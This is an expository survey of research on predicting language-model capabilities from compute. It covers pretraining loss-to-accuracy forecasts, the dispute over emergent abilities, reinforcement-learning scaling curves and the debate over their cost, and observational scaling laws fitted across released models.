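Gadre and colleagues used five small runs to predict the loss of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training each model took about 300 times the compute of the small runs, and each prediction was within 0.7% of the true loss.

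For the next step, they related loss L to a model's error rate, the share of answers it gets wrong:

error rate = u − v × e^(−wL)

The constants u, v and w come from the fit. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. This step needed a larger pilot model, with 1.4 billion parameters, so the target models used only a little over 20 times the compute of the runs in the fit.

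Gadre and colleagues applied the formula to the average error rate on 17 tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the prediction differed from the true average by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of its value, depending on the training text. Error rates on individual tasks were much harder to predict.

| Prediction error, relative to the true error rate | C4 text | RedPajama text | RefinedWeb text |
|---|---|---|---|
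| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation of a passage) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

If the true error rate on a task were 35%, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would be either 63% or 7%. Forecasts of the average across tasks are more accurate because forecast errors on different tasks partly cancel, but a developer that wants to sell a model for one kind of work also needs forecasts for the tasks in that work.

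Even for the average, the prediction error depends on which pilots and tasks are chosen. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter pilot raised the error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.64%. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat random guessing by 10 percentage points. This excludes tasks that only larger models can do, although they report that adding tasks on which models score near chance did not invalidate their results.

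### Why a lower loss can give a wrong answer

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified one reason why single multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. The researchers who run these tests usually turn a model's probabilities into a score in four steps:

1. They calculate the loss on the correct answer.
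2. They convert that loss back into a probability.
3. They divide it by the total probability of all the answers on offer, ignoring everything else the model could have written.
4. They mark the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The first two steps involve only the right answer. The last two also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which a curve for the right answer does not predict. For example, a model that gives 40% to the right answer of a four-way question is right if it splits the other 60% evenly, at 20% each, but wrong if it puts all 60% on one wrong answer.

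In the invented example below, three models of increasing size answer the same question.

| Model | Right answer | Most likely wrong answer | Other two combined | Right answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 42% | Correct |
| Medium | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 40% | Incorrect |
| Large | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 50% | Correct |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, so the loss on it falls steadily, from 4.6 to 3.9 to 3.2. But the medium model gets the question wrong because, at that size, one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Something like this is plausible in practice, because a model that has learned more about a subject should assign a higher probability to all the relevant answers, including the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but that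 for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

They measured the effect in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between pretraining compute and each measure of performance. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation for the probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the available answers, the share fell to about 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

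Using more questions may not solve the problem, because the shifts may not cancel out. If larger models become more likely to make the same kind of plausible mistake on many questions, the total score shifts too. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately. Their evidence is also correlational. It shows where the relationship with compute weakens, but not how large a forecast error the wrong answers cause.

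### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Some forecasters use the loss on the right answer as the intermediate step, instead of the average loss over ordinary text. Bhagia and others took this approach in a model ladder from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They used small models to fit two curves, one that predicts the loss on the right answer from model size and data, and another that predicts accuracy from that loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes these fits as strong but notes that the ladder covers only tasks in which the model ranks a fixed set of answers. It is unclear what should replace the loss on the right answer when a model writes a program, since many different programs may be correct.

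Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, propose skipping the intermediate step. If Q is a model's accuracy, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve, with accuracy rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A model with 1% accuracy would then go to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with each further tenfold increase in compute. The formula assumes that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, which is impossible if some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Krajewski and colleagues also give a version with a lower ceiling.

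They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The smallest was 0.5 points, on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An error of a few points can still be large relative to the score on a task that models rarely complete. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, the error of 1.5 points was 13% of the true score.

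Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method on their own runs, using the loss on the right answer as the intermediate quantity. Its average error was about three times that of the direct formula. They attribute this to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. Caballero and colleagues' formula, which includes a bend, did nearly as well as the direct formula overall and better on half of the benchmarks.

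These results favour the direct method for a developer about to train a model several times larger than its last one. They are weaker evidence about larger jumps in compute, because 6.7 times the compute is less than one order of magnitude. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that beat chance by less than 5 percentage points. They found that each task has a level of compute below which forecasts are unreliable.

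### Answers that models write themselves

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues described how the wrong options in a multiple-choice question compete with the right one. This doesn't happen when a model writes its own answer, but that alone does not make long forecasts reliable.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this with Pythia, a family of openly available models. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and, together with versions saved during training, covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. They attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and another 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

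They fitted this chance with a formula much like the direct one:

−log(pass-at-k) = E_k + A_k/C^(α_k)

The constants depend on k because extra attempts change the curve. On GSM8K, E_k was about 2 for a single attempt, which would cap the success rate at about 14% regardless of pretraining compute. By about 100 attempts, E_k was close to zero and the apparent cap had disappeared. The cap therefore applies to single attempts and does not show that the models cannot solve the problems.

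The researchers then tried to predict the largest model, trained with about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, from progressively smaller ones. For 1 or 100 attempts, forecasts became reliable once the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model within about one and a half orders of magnitude. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

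Even within the useful range, the forecast error for 1 or 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass-at-k). If the true success rate were 5%, an error of that size would put the forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%. That might be accurate enough to judge whether a model is worth training, but not to set a price that depends on how often it succeeds.

They found a more stable formula, which predicts a model's success rate from the probability it gives to a written reference solution. The formula's constants settled even when the fit used models up to five orders of magnitude smaller than the target. To use the formula before buying compute, a forecaster would also have to predict that probability for the larger model. In tests on the largest model, this formula was about as accurate as the one based on compute.

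### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers doubt that any smooth curve can predict performance on certain tasks. In 2022, Wei and others described "emergent" abilities, which small models appear to lack and larger models suddenly show. If such jumps are real, a developer could see no sign of a valuable ability in its small models and still gain it in the next large one, or could pay for a large model expecting a jump that doesn't happen.

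In 2023, a group that also included Schaeffer argued that the jumps can result from how researchers measure performance. An all-or-nothing score hides gradual progress, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task. A small test hides it too. Suppose three models of increasing size have success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On a test of 100 questions, their expected scores are 0.1, 1 and 10, so the first two will often score zero or one and the third will seem to have gained a new skill.

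On this view, researchers can restore a smooth trend with larger tests and finer measures. However, a measure can change gradually and still be hard to predict. In their 2024 work on wrong answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability of each answer, tracked compute better than accuracy did, but less closely than the probability of the right answer alone, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

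Du and others gave a different account in 2024, finding that performance on a task becomes predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a certain level. Such a threshold could exist even if some reported jumps came from poor measurement. A better test could extract a trend from small models if measurement is the problem, but if there is a threshold, small models with higher loss may provide no useful information about the task.

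The ladder studies mostly avoid tasks on which models score near chance, so they do not settle which explanation is right. Gadre and colleagues selected tasks on which small models already did well, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped the weakest runs. Their good results therefore apply to abilities that have already begun to appear.

### How many tasks scale reliably

The most pessimistic figure comes from a 2025 paper by Lourie and others, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Instead of improving smoothly, scores on some tasks jump, some fall as models grow, and others fall before they recover. No single formula fits all of these patterns.

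Some researchers are more optimistic. Gadre and colleagues accept that single tasks are noisy and predict an average instead. Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step method for much of the apparent unreliability. Their average error of 2 points is evidence against the claim that task scores are generally unpredictable, but it comes from 12 popular benchmarks and a short extrapolation. Many other tasks could still be hard to predict over longer extrapolations.

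Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that researchers should stop choosing a formula in advance. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, covering models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text. The network predicts a model's accuracy over the last 80% of a run from its accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens.

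The network tested by Hu and colleagues predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula that relates average loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss. This supports the idea that average loss discards useful information. The network's uncertainty estimates were also usable, since its 80% ranges contained the true result 77.6% of the time.

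Hu and colleagues also compared the standard formula with simply guessing the average score of the training models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the formula was off by 3.6 points on average, and the guess was off by 3.9. An error of a few points can therefore mean that a forecast is barely better than a guess, especially when the models being compared have similar scores.

The network needs the first fifth of a run, so a developer must already have the compute to use it. It can help the developer decide whether to continue training, but not whether to build the data centre.

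Lourie and colleagues suggest avoiding forecasts of task performance when comparing two model designs trained on the same data. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute, it should also reach every ability with less compute, even if nobody can predict when an ability will appear. This helps a developer choose what to train, but an investor still has to know what the extra compute will allow the model to do.

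### How far the tests reach

The table shows the largest runs that these studies predicted. Gadre and colleagues compare the target with all the runs in the fit combined, while in the other rows the comparison is with the largest single run in the fit.

| Study | Prediction | Compute of the largest target | Compute relative to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | About 300 times |
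| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Over 20 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | Loss | About 10^22 FLOP | At least 10 times |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | Written answers | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | Useful up to about 100 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 6.7 times |

All of these studies trained the pilots and the target on largely the same data, which developers often do not do. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, the formula still fitted general questions well, but performance on code and mathematics fell to chance. Gadre and colleagues found that the losses of models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, were often unpredictable on code but predictable on German text. A law fitted to one mixture of data therefore may not transfer to another,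 and it is hard to know in advance where it will fail.

The studies also stop at the end of pretraining. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems, which can change its task scores without any change in pretraining compute. Both Gadre and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues leave open how accurate their predictions would be after this further training.

Researchers who have already trained large models can use them to check their choice of small ones, but a developer choosing its small models before it buys the compute for a large one cannot. Gadre and colleagues, for example, dropped a group of small models that had done better than the general trend and kept four configurations that followed it. They could then check that the resulting line also matched their two large models.

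The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 2,500 times the compute of the biggest target in the table, which used about 4 × 10^22. To predict the loss of a 10^26 FLOP run without extrapolating by a larger factor than Gadre and colleagues tested, a developer would need pilots totalling about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the final run. To predict task scores within the factor that Krajewski and colleagues tested, the developer would need its largest pilot to use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 15% of the final run.

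## Reinforcement learning and inference compute: newer and shorter curves

Forecasters can no longer rely only on a model's training compute and the pretraining curve, because developers now divide their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference, and the split can change from one model to the next. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

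Two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability, depending on how that compute is divided among pretraining, RL and inference. A developer needs a separate curve for each use and some idea of how the gains combine. The public curves for RL and inference are only a few years old and cover much shorter ranges than the one for pretraining.

### An S-shaped curve for RL

In the usual form of RL for reasoning, the model makes several attempts, often 16, at a problem whose answer a program can check. The training algorithm rewards correct attempts, making them more likely and incorrect ones less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because there is no difference between them to learn from.

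If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of being mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures. A mixed group is almost certain at a 50% success rate, and the chance falls back to about 15% at a 99% success rate. Learning on a single problem therefore tends to be slow at first, then fast, then slow again, which is one reason to expect an S-shaped curve.

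Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, fitted a curve of this kind in the largest public study of RL scaling, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate (the share of correct attempts) after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches (not the constant A in the loss formula). C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

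Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate on another 1,000 problems from the same collection. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fit less stable.

In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000. In both cases, the later results closely followed the extrapolated curve. To see how much the fit varied, they trained the smaller model three times with the same recipe and put the margin of error on the ceiling at ±0.02. Even this small error can matter near the top of the curve. If the estimated ceiling is 61% but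 the true one is 59%, a pass rate of 60% will seem achievable when no amount of compute can reach it.

These forecasts covered factors of 2 and 2.8 in compute, while Gadre and colleagues predicted pretraining loss across a factor of about 300. The RL runs were also fairly small. Each chip that Khatri and colleagues used can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 GPU-hours is at most about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at that precision, under 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs.

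Each forecast also extended a run already under way, with the same model and data. Such forecasts, like those from Hu and colleagues' network, can therefore help a developer only after it has the chips.

### What moves the ceiling

Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a larger model also raised it substantially, as did replacing DAPO, a common formula for turning rewards into parameter updates, with either of two newer formulas. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning raised the ceiling too but slowed early progress, so a developer that compared short runs could have chosen the worse option.

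The choices that mainly affected speed included how to average over attempts, how to rescale rewards, which problems to repeat, and how to coordinate the chips that generate attempts with those that update the model. A coordination method that left fewer chips idle reached almost the same ceiling with much less compute.

This division depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants had similar ceilings, even the one without 32-bit arithmetic, although removing 32-bit arithmetic made a difference again on Scout. A fitted ceiling therefore describes one model trained in one way, and a developer can't treat it as the limit of RL in general.

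A forecaster also has to assume that training will remain stable, which a smooth early curve does not guarantee. Some of the options that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. They report close agreement with the extrapolated curves for stable recipes.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Many developers and researchers describe RL gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If a model scores 40% and gains 23 points per tenfold increase, it will score 63% with ten times the compute and 86% with a hundred times. The next tenfold increase would take it to 109%, which is impossible, so every log-linear rise in a percentage score must eventually flatten.

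The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on this kind of graph. The table compares an invented S-curve (starting at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1) with its tangent at the midpoint.

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Log-linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 1× | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2× | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10× | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100× | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Over a fourfold range around the midpoint, the two curves differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, far too little to notice in noisy test scores. At 100 times the midpoint, they differ by 26 points. A developer with data only from that fourfold range could therefore justify either a large further investment or none.

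In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in real training. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. On average, both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data used to fit them.

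In the additional training, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line than to the S-curve. The model that also trained on code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Adding about 10% more problems, of a different kind, was enough to change which formula gave the better forecast, and the excellent fit to the first 200 steps did not indicate that this would happen.

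Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. In their model of RL, a language model chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that earn rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem, they prove that the gain from training is close to both an S-curve and a straight line over a limited range. This explains why both formulas fit short runs of data well, but it isn't a reason to trust either one far beyond the data.

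### Other RL studies

The other recent studies agree that RL gains can be smooth, but they use different formulas. Tan, Geng and colleagues trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025). They fitted a power law to the failure rate, so their formula puts no ceiling below 100% on the success rate. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, they closely predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would improve, but that model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest one in the fit. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

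Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used a log-linear formula because most of their runs stopped well before any plateau. They argue that researchers cannot reliably estimate a ceiling unless their runs approach it. This limits how confident a developer should be in a ceiling fitted early in training, even though Khatri and colleagues' forecasts succeeded.

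Shen and colleagues also studied how pretraining and RL combine, which the other studies mostly leave out. They trained small language models on chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Their formula is

R = f(L) + g(N,T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the RL compute. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g gives the points gained per tenfold increase. Lower pretraining loss went with a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase.

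The best split therefore changes with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the RL share of the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Under the fitted formula, the best share was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are for success on a single attempt. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer would need to know how customers will use a model before choosing the split.

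The chess models used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for pretraining, less than a millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but did not test whether the best split holds for frontier models.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports log-linear forecasts that held over a longer range, up to two orders of magnitude of compute. However, it deals with RL agents more generally, and it measures them with a version of Elo, the rating system for chess players, because their average reward did not improve smoothly. A developer would still need to relate this rating to the work that customers pay for.

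Developers publish less detail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear gains on the model's training problems and smooth gains on problems held out of training. The announcement gives no formula, and it measures RL compute in training steps. If the model's answers get longer during training, later steps use more compute than earlier ones, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps would bend downwards when plotted against FLOP.

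### Ord's argument about cost

Even when performance improves smoothly with compute, buying more compute can be a poor investment if each improvement costs too much. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this is true of RL, and that inference has a different cost problem. He based his estimate mainly on two charts OpenAI published of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

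The first chart, from the launch of o1, has one panel for RL compute and one for inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see that each covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL compute therefore added about half as many points per tenfold increase.

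The second chart, from the launch of o3, shows the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL training compute increases by about four orders of magnitude across o1 and o3. Taken literally, one chart implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times the RL compute, and the other implies about 7,000 times. Ord's rule of thumb is 10,000 times for RL compute and 100 times for inference compute. In his account, using ten times the RL compute raises the score about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

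He attributes the difference to how little information RL provides. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, but in RL, it may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

RL nevertheless produced gains with little extra compute at first, because it started so small. The table follows his reasoning, with pretraining compute fixed at 1. Each row increases RL compute tenfold, which would add the same number of points each time under a log-linear trend.

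| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that other leading developers were not far behind and that after one more tenfold increase in RL compute, further increases would no longer be cheap.

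Developers could keep gaining from more inference compute, but they would have to pay for it every time someone used the model. Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often takes a score from about 20% to 80%, including for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. For some other models and tests, scores level off sooner. On this view, a developer cannot recover the cost by selling more, because more sales require more inference.

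Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combining this with his own ratio, he concluded that the same improvement would take about a million times as much RL compute.

### Replies to Ord

The million-fold figure depends heavily on the ratio between the RL and inference slopes. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000-fold. The charts also come from one company and one kind of test. The second chart combines two models, so any other improvement OpenAI made between o1 and o3 would appear as a gain from RL.

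The slope may also change as models improve. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining made later RL more productive. In Khatri and colleagues' study, Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. A slope measured on o1 and o3 could therefore understate what RL adds to a stronger base model, although developers also have to pay for that base model.

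Another objection is that no developer would scale up an inefficient method by a factor of a million without first looking for a better one. Khatri and colleagues found several changes that made RL faster or raised its performance ceiling, and Meta claims that its new pretraining methods reach a given capability with less than a tenth of the compute its previous model needed. Ord's projection is conditional on the methods of 2025, so better methods could make it too pessimistic even if he read the charts correctly.

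RL can also reduce the inference compute a model needs. Meta penalised Muse Spark during RL for reasoning at length. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. The number of tokens needed for a given score therefore depends on the earlier RL, so a developer can't treat the inference curve as fixed.

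Whether scaling up RL is worthwhile also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent equal compute on pretraining and RL. Another tenfold increase in RL would take nine times the pretraining compute. To get the same gain from inference on Ord's numbers, the developer would have to triple the compute for every answer, adding twice the model's existing inference compute. Scaling RL therefore takes less compute if the model would otherwise use more than 4.5 times its pretraining compute to serve customers over its lifetime, which is possible for a popular model. By the same reasoning, scaling RL is a poor choice for a model that few people will use or that the developer will soon replace.

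Only the arithmetic in the table survives these objections to Ord's argument. Developers increased RL compute by several orders of magnitude while barely increasing their total training cost, and they can't do that again once RL accounts for half of the total. A planner who projects further gains like those from o1 to o3 should not assume they will cost as little.

### Amodei's claim about RL scaling

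Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic saw "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He added that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic was seeing such gains across a wide variety of tasks.

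Patel had just pointed out that RL had no publicly known scaling law comparable to the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues had published their formula four months earlier, but it describes particular recipes at a modest scale. Anthropic has not published a scaling law to support Amodei's claim, so outsiders cannot check which tasks he meant, how many orders of magnitude the trend covers, or how well early results predicted later ones.

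Amodei's claim is also compatible with much of Ord's. Ord agrees that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of RL compute, but objects that each tenfold increase adds too few points. Amodei did not say how steep Anthropic's curves were. If they are as shallow as the ones Ord read from OpenAI's charts, RL could keep working as Amodei says and still become too expensive to scale much further. A developer can check this for its own models, but an investor who can't see the curves has little evidence either way.

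### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all public RL curves for language models are for mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Much of the work developers hope to sell cannot be checked this way, and it is uncertain how much models improve at that work when they are trained on checkable problems.

The evidence on transfer between tasks is mixed. Khatri and colleagues saw steady gains on AIME problems from outside their training collection, but these were still mathematics problems. With smaller batches, scores on the outside problems sometimes stopped improving while the pass rate on the original collection kept rising, so a correct forecast for one set of problems could mislead a developer about another. Tan and colleagues found consistent gains on new mathematics tests, only marginal gains on code and science, and worse results on logic puzzles for their larger models.

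Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. In the longer runs of the Qwen models, forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. These other tasks also had answers the researchers could score. Work without clear answers could be harder to forecast, and without an agreed score there would be no curve to fit.

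Amodei expects the problem to shrink as developers train on a wider range of tasks. He compares this with pretraining, where early models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly and later ones trained on much of the internet did far better. He said Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. But he also said his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that can't be checked, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

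## Trends measured across released models

Developers have released hundreds of models that anyone can download and test, often with enough detail to estimate the training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. Researchers can therefore study how scores change with compute, without training anything, by comparing these models' scores with their estimated training compute. Such observational studies need little compute themselves and cover a wider range of training compute than most ladders of pilot runs. They can also include models that have been through the later stages of training, which the ladder studies leave out.

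Trends across released models are hard to attribute to compute because the models differ in many other ways. A 2026 model with ten times the compute of a 2024 model probably also had better data and a better training method, and nobody has a copy of the 2024 model that differs only in compute.

David Owen tried the simplest version of this approach in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He pooled models from different developers, fitted their scores against training compute and extrapolated by one order of magnitude. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. His method assumes that the same amount of compute yields the same performance whichever developer uses it.

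### Shared capabilities and family efficiency

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) allowed for differences between developers in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have only been through pretraining. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

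Models that do well on one of the eight benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a single weighted combination of the scores, roughly an average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more combinations raised this to about 97%. One of these emphasises mathematics and code, and the other mostly reflects programming.

With one capability, S, their method comes down to two equations:

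S = p × log C + q

log(Q/(1 − Q)) = w × S + z

C is training compute and Q is accuracy on the task of interest. The constants p and q differ between model families, while w and z are the same for all, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. For example, suppose that capability, S, rises by 1 in two families for every tenfold increase in compute, but q is 0.5 higher in one of them. That family needs 10^−0.5, or about a third, of the other's compute to reach the same capability.

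Within model families, the main capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because open families usually contain only three to five model sizes, and a straight line fits three points easily.

The tests on held-out models are more informative. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. On tasks that Wei and others had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, accuracy followed a smooth S-curve, and the weaker models were enough to locate the steep part. Forecasts from compute alone were much less accurate. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The curves still predicted performance well, even for Llama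 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model.

However, these forecasts start from the new model's own benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B's scores on ordinary tests, not its compute, to predict its scores on other tasks. They forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent in the same way, though GPT-4 was the only held-out model on one of the two agent tests and one of two on the other.

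A developer that has not yet bought its compute has no such scores, so it has to predict S from the first equation, using values of p and q measured on its own earlier models. If it changes its training method, those values change, and it can't measure the new ones without training new models.

### Prediction intervals for held-out models

Ruan and colleagues predict a single score for each model. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) add a range in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, with four underlying skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. In their statistical model, a language model's level in each skill is its family's hidden starting level plus an amount that depends on its number of parameters and training tokens.

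The prediction for an untested model is a range of scores from repeated simulations. Each simulation draws a plausible set of constants, then a plausible starting level for the model's family given the scores of its other members, then a score for the model. The range contains the middle 95% of these scores.

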